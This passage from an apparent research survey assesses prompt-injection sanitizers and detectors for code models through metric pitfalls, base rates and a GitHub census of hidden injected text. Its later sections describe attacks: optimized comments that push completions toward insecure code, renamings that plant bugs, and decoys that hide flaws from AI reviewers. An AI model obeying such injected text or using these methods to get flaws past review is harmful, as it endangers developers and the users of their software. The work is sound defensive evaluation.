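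Scores for lines and tokens depend on where the nodes are and how long they are. Suppose the two triggers are on different lines, the flagged trigger shares its line with one flagged benign node, and the other two flagged benign nodes share a third line. The detector has then flagged two lines per poisoned file, one of them correctly. Suppose also that the flagged trigger is a 30-token comment, the missed trigger has 10 tokens, and each benign node is a one-token name.

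| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Line | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Node | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

All four rows are correct. This detector is reliable for quarantining poisoned files, but using it to clean them would leave half of the triggers in place and damage three harmless nodes for every trigger removed. Counting by token favours the detector because the one trigger it finds is long and the pieces of code it wrongly flags are short. Those errors may still matter, since changing a one-token name can break a program.

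### From nodes back to files

Converting in the other direction can make a good node-level result look poor. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of benign nodes may seem accurate, but a clean file with 200 nodes gives it 200 chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of clean files with at least one flag is:

```text
1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.87
```

To leave 95% of such files untouched, the detector would need a node-level false positive rate of about 0.026%, or one mistake in 3,900 nodes.

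The mistakes probably aren't independent. A detector that wrongly flags one Japanese comment will probably flag the others in the same file. A rate of 1% still means an average of two false flags per clean file, but if each affected file had ten, only 20% of clean files would be affected. A node-level false positive rate therefore can't replace a direct count of how many clean files the sanitizer alters.

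The rule for turning flags on individual lines or tokens into a verdict on a whole file also matters. DePA flags a whole task if a single line exceeds its threshold. Rennervate, a sanitizer by Zhong and colleagues, uses a more cautious rule. It averages each token's score with those of its neighbours and classifies a text as injected only if more than five consecutive tokens look malicious. Across five models, it wrongly flagged 0.46% to 2.42% of clean texts.

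The averaging helped most on unfamiliar data. With Dolly, one of the five models, removing it lowered detection accuracy from 97.88% to 97.26% on Zhong and colleagues' own dataset, but from 96.65% to 87.75% on a combination of tasks that Rennervate had not seen in training.

In Zhong and colleagues' published algorithm, the sanitizer removes every token it flags, even when the run of flagged tokens is too short to count as an injection. A text can therefore be judged clean and still lose words, which a tester who looked only at the verdicts would miss.

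### What makes a node malicious?

The simplest way to label a test set is to mark whatever the attacker inserted. Zhong and colleagues did this and checked 1,000 randomly chosen examples by hand. Cheng and colleagues instead define a trigger by its effect on the output, but they do not explain how they used this definition to label individual nodes. Their samples come in benign and adversarial pairs, so they could have marked every node that differs between the two, but a node can differ without contributing to the attack.

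The definition applies to a set of nodes, and several sets can satisfy it. If neutralizing a false comment restores the safe answer, neutralizing that comment along with a harmless one will usually restore it too. A tester would need an additional rule to choose among them, such as taking the smallest set that works, though even that doesn't settle every case.

**Duplicated triggers.** Suppose a file contains three copies of a trigger and any one of them is enough to mislead the model. The smallest set that works contains all three. But a tester who neutralized them one at a time would see no change in the answer and label each copy benign. CodeSentinel's third layer has the same weakness because it also neutralizes one node at a time. When Cheng and colleagues placed identical triggers in several locations, CodeSentinel's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62. (Their table labels this score AUROC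 and their text calls it F1. AUROC seems more likely, because they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere.)

One remedy is to clean the input repeatedly. PISanitizer makes up to five passes, removing one group of tokens each time. When the input contained three copies of an injection, the attack succeeded in 4% of cases, compared with 82% without a defence. An attacker could try more than five copies, which *PISanitizer* did not test.

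An attack might work only when two triggers are present together, such as a misleading function name and a false comment. Neutralizing either one would stop it, so labelling both nodes malicious would penalize a sanitizer that stops the attack by removing only one. It would be fairer to count the attack as found whenever the flagged nodes include any set whose removal restores the safe output (in this case, either node alone). This requires more runs of the victim model, because the tester has to try different combinations. The triggers are also harder to find if they are in different files, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeSentinel does not fully address such attacks.

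Tree-sitter creates a separate node each time a name appears. If an attacker gives a misleading name to a variable that occurs 12 times, the file has 12 malicious nodes, but CodeSentinel neutralizes them all with one consistent renaming. If it also misses a malicious comment and wrongly removes three harmless ones, counting every occurrence gives 12 hits, three false alarms and one miss, for an F1 of 0.86. Counting each distinct name once gives only one hit, and F1 falls to 0.33. Counting every occurrence can also lower a sanitizer's score, because wrongly renaming a harmless variable that occurs 12 times counts as 12 mistakes instead of one. Cheng and colleagues do not say which way they counted.

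A sanitizer's score can depend on the unit of detection when the text it removes only partly matches the injected text. Suppose a comment contains 32 tokens of useful documentation followed by eight tokens of injected text. A sanitizer that deletes the whole comment gets a perfect score at node level, but its token precision is only 8/40 = 0.20. Another sanitizer that removes six of the injected tokens and keeps the documentation has a token recall of 0.75, but a node-level tester has to decide whether that counts as detecting the comment. Testers often require a minimum overlap, such as half of the malicious text. They need to choose this minimum before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick one that favours their own method.

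### How to average the scores

After choosing units and labels, the tester can still combine results in several ways. Pooling adds up all the hits and mistakes before calculating F1, so attacks with many triggers count for more. Averaging by family calculates F1 for each attack family, then gives every family equal weight.

Suppose a test has two families of attacks. The first has 90 triggers, and the detector finds 81 of them and raises 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. The second has 10 triggers, and the detector finds 3 and raises 7 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.30. The average by family is 0.60, but the pooled F1 is 0.84. The pooled score better estimates performance if real attacks have the same mix as the test. The family average makes it easier to see that the detector barely works against the second family.

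Cheng and colleagues average scores across attack families. CodeSentinel's six scores range from 0.66 for CoTDeceptor, an attack on models that audit code, to 0.90 for INSEC, an attack on code completion. Their mean is 0.795, which matches the reported 0.80. The paper does not give the number of samples or nodes in each family, so readers can't calculate the pooled score. The average also doesn't show that CodeGarrison outscored CodeSentinel on one family, Flashboom, which uses decoys (0.85 to 0.79).

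A tester can also calculate F1 for each file and average the results, which gives a file with one trigger as much weight as a file with 20. PISanitizer's reported averages appear to be calculated this way, over long inputs instead of files. Its average token precision is 0.80 and its average recall is 0.90, which have a harmonic mean of 0.85, but its reported F1 is 0.82. The difference is larger for one attack on the LCC data, where precision and recall are both 0.62 and F1 is 0.56. These numbers are compatible if F1 was calculated for each input and then averaged.

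Clean files create a problem for this method because they contain no triggers. In the earlier example of 100 files, each poisoned file has an F1 of 0.33, but F1 is undefined for the 50 clean files with no flags. Leaving them out gives an average of 0.33. Scoring them 1 for correctly flagging nothing raises the average to 0.67, and scoring them 0 lowers it to 0.17.

### How did a file classifier get a node-level score?

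Cheng and colleagues do not state how they converted the older defences' outputs to node-level verdicts. The conversion is fairly simple for KillBadCode, which flags tokens that a tester can match to the nodes containing them. CodeGarrison gives one verdict for the whole sample, so the tester has to invent a rule for assigning it to nodes. DePA flags lines, and its difficulty falls between the two because a line can contain several nodes and a long node can cover several lines.

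The choice of counting rule could change how defences rank. Suppose the same 100 files include 50 poisoned ones with two triggers each, and every file has 20 candidate nodes, four on each line. A file classifier catches 45 of the poisoned files and wrongly flags five clean ones. A line scorer finds 75 of the 100 lines that contain a trigger and wrongly flags 25 others. A node sanitizer finds 80 triggers, with 20 false alarms.

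One possible rule is to score each defence in its own unit. Another is to treat every candidate node in a flagged file or line as flagged:

| Defence | F1 in its own unit | F1 if every node in a flagged file or line counts as flagged |
|---|---|---|
| File classifier | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Node sanitizer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Line scorer | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The file classifier drops from first place to last even though its behaviour hasn't changed. A tester could also remove nodes one at a time and flag only the one that most affects the classifier's verdict. If this identified a trigger in 36 of the 45 poisoned files the classifier caught, its F1 would be 0.48.

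Judging by the published scores, CodeGarrison probably did not use the second rule in the table, which counts every candidate node in a flagged file as flagged. Under that rule, even with perfect recall, an F1 of 0.70 would require at least 54% of those nodes to be malicious, and CodeGarrison's 0.85 on Flashboom would require at least 74%. Ordinary code contains many harmless names, strings and comments, so these proportions are implausible unless the samples were very short or the attack changed most of their names.

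Cheng and colleagues may have used something closer to a whole-sample score, or run CodeGarrison on small fragments. A whole-sample score would have made CodeGarrison's task easier by not requiring it to locate anything. CodeSentinel's lead of 0.10 would then understate its advantage at finding what to edit. A conversion rule that flagged too much code would have had the opposite effect. For readers to interpret that lead, the paper would need to publish the conversion rule and each defence's score in its own unit.

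DePA scored much higher at locating dead code than at identifying poisoned tasks, so the task matters even for a single defence. Tsai and colleagues call the score for locating dead code "accuracy" in some places and "precision" in others, and they give no formula. If it is precision, it depends heavily on how much dead code the test contains.

One test of DePA on the MBPP programming problems used poisoned programs containing either one or 20 pieces of dead code. With one piece, dead code made up 23% of the program, and DePA's locating score was 0.95. With 20 pieces, dead code made up 86%, and DePA scored 0.86, the same precision as a detector that flagged lines at random. The locating score of ONION, a word-level method used for comparison, rose from 0.14 to 0.86 in one version, even though its F1 for identifying poisoned tasks fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

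### Sanitizers that remove tokens

Several sanitizers for general text work on tokens, so they avoid these conversions. They differ in what they treat as malicious and in how directly their developers measured localization.

*CommandSans* describes a sanitizer that removes any instruction addressed to an AI system from the output of an agent's tools, without judging whether the instruction is malicious. This makes training easier, because its developers could use ordinary instruction-tuning data (examples of requests and answers) instead of collecting injections. On AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, the sanitizer reduced attack success from 34% to 3%. Across five benchmarks, it reduced attack success by a factor of 7 to 19, with no reported loss in the agents' usefulness. These results measure how cleaning affects attack success and usefulness, not what share of the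 removed tokens was malicious.

Applied to code, the CommandSans definition would produce different labels from CodeSentinel's. A project's genuine advice to coding agents could count as text to remove because it addresses an AI system, while a misleading variable name would not count because it gives no instruction. A sanitizer could therefore score perfectly under this definition and still miss many of the attacks in Cheng and colleagues' test.

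Rennervate uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the one a model is generating. A small classifier takes the attention from up to 32 tokens of the model's response and decides whether each input token belongs to an injection. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 100,000 examples and tested detection on another 10,000, half of them clean. It classified whole texts with 97.88% to 99.58% accuracy across the five models. Removing the flagged tokens from 1,000 injected texts reduced the attack success rate, which had ranged from 60.8% to 85.9%, to at most 0.2%.

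Zhong and colleagues had token labels, but their main localization results use Jaccard similarity, which compares the sanitized text with the original text before the injection. It divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in either. Most of Rennervate's scores were between 0.9 and 1.0. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a short injection adds few new words. If the original text has 150 distinct words and an injection adds ten, the similarity is 150/160 = 0.94 before the sanitizer removes anything.

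Zhong and colleagues got less favourable results when they measured the damage by how often a judge preferred the model's answer to the cleaned text over its answer to the original. A score of 50% would mean no loss. On their own dataset, the five models scored between 43.6% and 46.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, the score fell as low as 1.9%, even though Jaccard similarity mostly stayed above 0.8. The injections in those tasks included data for the attacker's task as well as an instruction, and Rennervate often failed to remove all of that data. The lowest score came from a grammar-correction task, where a single wrong token can spoil the answer.

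PISanitizer also uses attention, but it needs no training. It prompts a local model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to follow any instructions in the outside text and has it generate a single token. The input tokens that receive the most attention probably belong to an instruction. PISanitizer smooths the attention scores, joins nearby peaks into groups, and removes the group with the highest peak if it exceeds a threshold.

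The grouping works better than judging tokens separately. On a question-answering dataset, a low threshold for individual tokens limited attack success to 2% but reduced the score on clean inputs from 0.59 to 0.54. A high threshold preserved the clean score but let 16% of attacks succeed. With grouping, the clean score stayed at 0.59 and 1% of attacks succeeded.

Of these three sanitizers, PISanitizer has the most direct localization results, because its developers measured precision and recall for the removed tokens. It removed an average of only 0.81 tokens from clean inputs thousands of tokens long. It did worse on code, with an average F1 across six attacks of 0.66 on LCC, compared with 0.92 on a set of government reports.

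PISanitizer stopped most attacks on LCC without removing every injected token. In the simplest attack, which inserted an instruction with no added tricks, it removed only 53% of the injected tokens on average. Attack success still fell from 33% to 4%, presumably because many instructions no longer work after losing a few important words.

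## How much precision survives when attacks are rare?

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the material a sanitizer examines, as well as on the unit of counting. Researchers put many attacks into a test so that they have enough to measure recall. Attacks are very rare in ordinary repositories, so a much larger share of the sanitizer's flags will be wrong there, even if its error rates are the same.

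### From error rates to precision

Let R be recall, F the false positive rate, and π the share of items that are malicious. Out of N items, a sanitizer correctly flags πRN and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN. Precision is therefore:

```text
precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)
```

The ratio of correct to false flags is often easier to use:

```text
correct flags / false flags = (R / F) × π / (1 − π)
```

Precision depends on both the detector, through R/F, and the share of attacks where it runs, through π/(1 − π). If attacks become ten times rarer, the detector needs a false positive rate about ten times lower to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% when 0.1% are. Lowering the rate of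 wrong interventions to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

CodeSentinel's published error rates come from a test in which Cheng and colleagues varied the tokenizer. In one setting, recall was 97.9%, precision was 94.0% and the false positive rate was 6.2%, which together imply that about half of the test items were malicious. Another setting had a false positive rate of 32.3%. The table applies both false positive rates to rarer attacks, assuming perfect recall for the 32.3% rate, and adds a hypothetical detector with a much lower false positive rate.

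| Share of items that are malicious | Precision at F = 32.3%, R = 100% | Precision at F = 6.2%, R = 97.9% | Precision at F = 0.1%, R = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 26% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 14% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues describe detection as stable across tokenizers. On a balanced test, F1 makes the difference look modest, since a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 32.3% still scores 0.86, compared with 0.96 in the better setting. But it wrongly flags five times as much benign material. If these rates apply to nodes, a clean file with 200 candidate nodes would receive about 12 wrong edits in the better setting and 65 in the other. (The F1 of 0.96 is well above CodeSentinel's average of 0.80 in the main comparison, so this test probably used easier samples or a different unit.)

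### What an AUROC of 0.82 leaves out

CodeSentinel's node-level AUROC is 0.82, but users can't predict precision from that figure alone. AUROC measures only how malicious nodes rank against benign ones, so it would still be 0.82 if attacks were a thousand times rarer.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. All false positive rates from 0 to 100% count equally, although nobody would use a sanitizer that flags half of all harmless code. Consider two hypothetical detectors:

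- Detector A scores 64% of malicious nodes above every benign node and ranks the rest at random.
- Detector B mixes all the malicious nodes evenly among the highest-scoring 36% of benign nodes.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.82, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 64% of malicious nodes and B catches 3%. If 1% of nodes are malicious, A's precision at that rate is 39% and B's is 2.7%. Cheng and colleagues publish CodeSentinel's curve but do not state its recall at any low false positive rate.

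They also don't give the share of malicious nodes in their test, but the two main scores can be used to estimate a lower limit. If the ROC curve gets steadily flatter, as is usual, an AUROC of 0.82 means that recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.64. An F1 of 0.80 would then require at least 42% of the nodes to be malicious. This limit is rough, because 0.80 is an average over six attack families and the real curve may have a different shape. It still suggests that malicious nodes were far more common in the test than in an ordinary repository, where nearly every name, string and comment is harmless.

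Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is more informative. *PromptShield* (2025) applies this measure to PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.82% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.91% of benign inputs. Lowering the false positive rate to 1.03% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.81%.

A precision-recall curve shows the same trade-off when attacks make up a stated share of the data. A detector that ranks items at random has an area under this curve equal to that share, so the baseline falls as attacks become rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two curves on records of agents' actions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.232 when 2% of the records contained attacks. At a threshold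 meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. If only 0.1% of the records contained attacks, precision at the same threshold would fall to 0.004.

Testers can weight their results to represent any share of attacks, so they don't need a test set in which attacks are as rare as in real use. They do need a lot of benign material, because a detector that flags none of 1,000 benign files could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The benign material also has to be realistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* found that precision depended as much on the kind of benign records in the test as on how rare attacks were.

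### A census of hidden text on GitHub

To find out how rare real attacks are, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden in HTML comments. Their census, dated November 2026, included all public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The remaining items came from GH Archive, an incomplete public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

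| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Scan all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, after removing known bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Screen with a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Check with a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Remove items whose hidden text all came from templates | 5,251 |
| Review by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of the items the second model had kept. Many projects put hidden guidance in the templates that contributors fill in, and GitHub copies it into every new issue or pull request. A detector given only the finished item will treat this guidance as something the contributor hid. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025, and removed an item only if all its hidden text matched.

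Reviewers then examined each of the remaining 5,251 items along with its repository. They counted text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They excluded tests that people ran on their own agents and harmless probes clearly identified as security tests. When a hidden marker seemed to be part of a project's own system, they looked for the code or agent instructions that read it. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed.

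The review left 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI systems. Only 43 of them were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items scanned. Another 1,519 were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents. In 374 items, the text steered what an AI wrote, such as the language of a code review, and in 345 it restricted what agents could do. Nakibly and Babo also searched the README files of two million popular repositories and found attacks in four, but found none in 250,000 newly created repositories.

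The automatic labels were much less reliable than these final counts. The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of them, a precision of 3%. The 987 false alarms were only about seven in every million items scanned, but they still far outnumbered the real attacks. The model had put the other 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks in a different category, so its recall on the confirmed attacks was 74%. Its true recall may be lower because nobody reviewed the items that the models had discarded.

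A search for known phrases did little better. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of them were false positives. Of those false positives, 53 were ordinary English, including phrases as common as "new instructions".

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks would work by replaying them offline. They gave each attack to five current models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with simulated tools that recorded requests but carried nothing out. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied fully or partly with eight attacks (19%), and the other four complied with none. With the HTML comments removed, no model carried out an injected action. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the test instructions only approximated those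 of the real projects, so the success rate could differ in practice.

The replay also affects the base rate. Cheng and colleagues count an item as a trigger only if it causes the malicious output. Eight of the 142.7 million items met that condition for GPT-5.6 Luna, or about one in 18 million, and none did for the other models.

### What those numbers mean for a detector

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% had scanned everything in the census:

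```text
correct alarms = 0.90 × 43            ≈ 39
false alarms   = 0.001 × 142,716,035  ≈ 143,000
precision      = 39 / 143,039         ≈ 0.03%
```

Only about one alarm in 3,700 would be correct. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, finding the 39 attacks would take about 2,400 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 3.7 million. An automatic sanitizer would save this review time, but it would alter about 143,000 harmless items.

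A simple filter can improve precision by removing material that cannot contain the attack. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments, and only 4.9 million items still had hidden text after bot markers were removed. Running the same detector on only those items would produce about 4,900 false alarms and raise precision to 0.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly recommends checking only the interactions where an attack could do the most harm.

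Attackers also concentrate on certain projects. Four of the 43 attacks targeted Google's Gemini CLI, the latest in issue number 28,901. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so attacks made up at least one in 7,200 of that project's items at that point. The same detector would have a precision of about 11% there, about 400 times its precision across GitHub. A project that estimated its risk from the GitHub-wide average could be badly wrong, so testers should report precision for a range of plausible attack rates.

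None of these rates applies directly to the attacks in CodeSentinel's test. The census covers only hidden text and leaves out visible injections, commit messages, source code and agent instruction files, so it would miss an adversarial variable name or a misleading string in a source file. Such attacks could be more or less common than the ones Nakibly and Babo found. The census also counts whole items, while CodeSentinel scores nodes, and even a poisoned file usually contains many benign nodes for each malicious one.

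### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The formula for precision treats the false positive rate as fixed, but it varies with the kind of benign material. Software repositories contain a lot of harmless text that resembles an injection:

| Material | Why it resembles an attack | How often it appeared in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions | They quote real attacks | 29 of the 116 false phrase matches |
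| Tests of sanitizers and detectors | They contain sample attacks | 12 of the 116 false phrase matches |
| Issue and pull request templates | They contain hidden instructions | 7,890 of the 13,141 items the second model kept |
| Messages to a project's own agents | They give an AI hidden commands | 1,519 validated items, 101 of which the second model had labelled as attacks |
| Limits on contributors' agents | They tell an AI what it must not do | 345 validated items |
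| Settings for a team's AI reviewer | They change how an AI responds | About 40% of the 374 items that steer an AI's writing |

Technical documentation causes similar problems. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combination of defences had a false positive rate of 5.7% on benign retrieved text. Most of the false positives involved language that resembled instructions, such as descriptions of system commands.

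Wording alone is sometimes not enough to tell whether a text is an attack. A project can legitimately configure its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. CodeSentinel computes its scores from the prompt and the code without considering who wrote them, so its influence test could flag a legitimate instruction because the model follows it. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. Removing every HTML comment would also have stopped the replayed attacks, but it would delete the legitimate messages in the table.

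### Tests of over-flagging

The best-known test of this problem is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with a detector designed to raise fewer false alarms. The preprint, titled *InjecGuard* after the detector's earlier name (Li and Liu, 2024), describes how the set was built. Li and Liu listed candidate words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, then refined the list with a language model and three human evaluators. They had GPT-4o-mini write sentences containing one, two or three of the words, and checked by hand that the sentences were harmless.

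| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught in other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |

A detector that never flagged anything would pass every NotInject sentence, so the score is only useful alongside recall. PromptGuard and LlamaGuard3 show the two extremes. To train InjecGuard, Li and Liu gave an early version each vocabulary token as a separate input and noted which ones it flagged. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples using those tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, with no loss of recall.

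Some newer detectors do well on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one attack-related word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, the rates were 1.8% and 10.6%. But a good score on these short, artificial sentences is weak evidence that a detector will do well on other kinds of text, as a later test of PIGuard itself showed.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on recorded outputs from agents' tools, with no attacks present. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. If a task fails whenever a detector blocks an output it needs, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. Across the fifteen detectors, false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%.

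A detector's false positive rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 0.7% of 1,533 from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate, so a detector can have useful recall with few false alarms. But even a 0.7% rate would be far too high for a scan of all GitHub, and zero false positives in 339 outputs can't rule out a true rate just below 1%.

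Liu also tested passages from GitHub README files, which are closer to the material a code model reads. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them, mostly because of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing the markup lowered the rate to 5.6%. Two older detectors, from Deepset and Fmops, flagged every README passage, so Liu left them out of the main comparison.

Training on difficult benign examples may help only with examples of the same kind. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding difficult benign examples to the training data nearly eliminated errors on prompts they had curated, but many errors remained on the public prompts. No threshold gave any of their three trained detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at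 most 10% on the public prompts. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not estimate how often a detector would err in daily use.

Models trained to resist injections also have this problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one token common in attack data to a benign prompt increased false refusals by up to 50%.

Fewer tests use code. In *PIDS-Bench*, a detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in code-related text, despite near-perfect recall elsewhere. Lowering its threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on benign code but do not report how often it flags quoted attacks, templates or a project's instructions to its own agents.

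## Which attacks are used in the tests, and what does each one test?

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on pairs of benign and adversarial samples from six attack families. They split the samples into training, validation and test sets by repository as well as by family, so code from one project should not appear in both the data used to set thresholds and the test data. They do not report how the benign and adversarial samples in a pair differ.

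INSEC and ShadowCode insert optimized fragments where they have little or no effect on how the program runs. XOXO and ITGen make natural-looking changes that preserve the program's behaviour. Flashboom and CoTDeceptor mislead a model that reviews code for security flaws.

### Optimized fragments: INSEC and ShadowCode

An INSEC attacker tries to make a code-completion service suggest insecure code but remain useful enough that the developer notices nothing. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) achieved this in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* with short comments that a search program had tuned against the model. The comments mix words, code, symbols and characters from several scripts, and people can rarely understand them.

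The tests covered seven completion systems, including CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot, and 16 types of security flaw in five programming languages. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws, checked the completions. The share of insecure completions rose by around 50 percentage points; for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, it rose from 22% to 73%. On ordinary programming problems, the systems kept more than 78% of their original pass rate, and the two commercial ones kept almost all of it.

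In the INSEC attack, Jenko and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the request itself and adds a comment there, rather than planting it in outside code. They demonstrated this with an editor plug-in that changes what Copilot sends. A sanitizer that cleans retrieved files before the editor assembles the request would miss the comment. A plug-in that can alter Copilot might also be able to switch off a sanitizer on the same computer. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they adapted INSEC to outside code, where it may work less well because its effect depends on the comment's position.

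ShadowCode fits the usual threat better. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the ShadowCode paper, assumes that the fragment arrives in a package, a copied snippet or a file that a retrieval system collects. The attacker also has the more specific goal of making the model write particular code at a particular point. The fragment is 12 tokens long and usually sits in a comment. It also worked in variable assignments and output text, with success rates about 6 to 15 percentage points lower.

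Yang and colleagues tested 31 combinations of goal and programming language on two sizes of CodeGemma and on CodeGeeX2. The attack succeeded in 82.0% to 86.6% of cases on average, depending on the model. Without an attack, the same models produced the target code in 8.4% to 15.0% of cases, so the fragment added 70 to 78 percentage points. Fragments tuned on CodeGeeX2 also worked on Copilot, with success rates of 67.7% to 90.4% across the three languages.

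Both attacks use a small amount of text to which a language model assigns low probability, so they test whether a defence can find a short anomaly in a long file. Cheng and colleagues designed CodeSentinel's layer 2 with these two families of attack in mind. Phrase filters have fewer phrases to match, since the fragments rarely contain a readable command. A classifier that judges whole samples may also struggle to detect them. When Yang and colleagues plotted a model's internal representations of 1,640 code segments, the clean and injected ones were almost indistinguishable.

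### Natural-looking changes: XOXO and ITGen

In XOXO, the attacker is a contributor who can commit changes to a shared project. The attacker renames variables or functions consistently, so the program behaves as before. When a colleague later asks a coding assistant for new code, the assistant includes the renamed code as context, and the new names lead the model to write buggy or insecure code. A human reviewer has little reason to object to the renaming, because the changed file contains no error.

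In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, on Python problems. Each request included three other solved problems as context. On average, the attack introduced a bug in 83.67% of cases. In a separate test, it led models to write working code with a security flaw in 52.26% of cases.

These rates count only the problems that a model solved correctly before the attack. In the security test, the models solved 36% to 52% of tasks beforehand, so the attack introduced a flaw in very roughly 19% to 27% of all tasks. An attack counts as successful if a search finds at least one harmful renaming for that problem. Finding one took 20 to 501 queries on average for a bug, and about 2,900 to 5,900 for a security flaw. A real attacker would have to guess what the victim will ask for and reproduce the context well enough to run this search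 in advance. Štorek and colleagues made the attack work against Copilot, and the vendor has since fixed that case.

ITGen, by Huang, Sun and Yan, also replaces identifiers. In *CoTDeceptor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) say it uses feedback from failed attempts to decide what to replace. They rate it ineffective against reviewers that reason step by step, but their comparison gives only a tick or a cross for each property, with no success rates.

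Ordinary names give phrase filters and probability scores little to detect. The remaining signal is the names' influence on the model, which CodeSentinel's layer 3 measures. XOXO could still be hard for that layer to catch, because layer 3 neutralizes one node at a time and XOXO combines several renamings when no single one is enough. Layer 3 also examines only the next token, but the flaws in the case studies by Štorek and colleagues came from the model leaving out a safety check, which may happen well after that token.

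### Misleading a reviewer: Flashboom and CoTDeceptor

The Flashboom attacker publishes code with a real security flaw and adds other functions that draw a reviewing model's attention away from it. A developer finds the code and asks a model to check it before use. The attacker doesn't control which model the developer chooses or how they word the question. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*, tested the attack on several open models, using code in more than one language. The decoys' highest success rates were 96.3% on CodeLlama and 83.05% on Gemma. In a case study, Copilot found seven problems in a blockchain program, including the most important one. After the attack, it missed that one and reported ten unrelated issues.

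Each added function can be ordinary code, so a defence has to detect how the function relates to the rest of the program, as CodeSentinel's layer 1 is meant to do. Flashboom's developers had found that simple disguises, such as giving a vulnerable function a harmless name, failed against most of the models they tried. This is an early hint that renaming may matter less when a model reviews code than when it writes code.

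CoTDeceptor, two of whose developers also worked on Flashboom, disguises the harmful code itself so that a reviewer that reasons step by step will approve it. The main test used 15 categories of vulnerability. DeepSeek-R1 approved the disguised code in 14 of them, but it had missed two of those before the code was disguised, so the attack hid 12 of the 13 flaws it could originally detect. GPT-5 approved the disguised code in ten categories, including one it had originally missed. The CoTDeceptor paper reports that an older method, CodeBreaker, got past DeepSeek-R1 in two categories, but DeepSeek-R1 had missed the same two in the original code, so CodeBreaker had no measurable effect.

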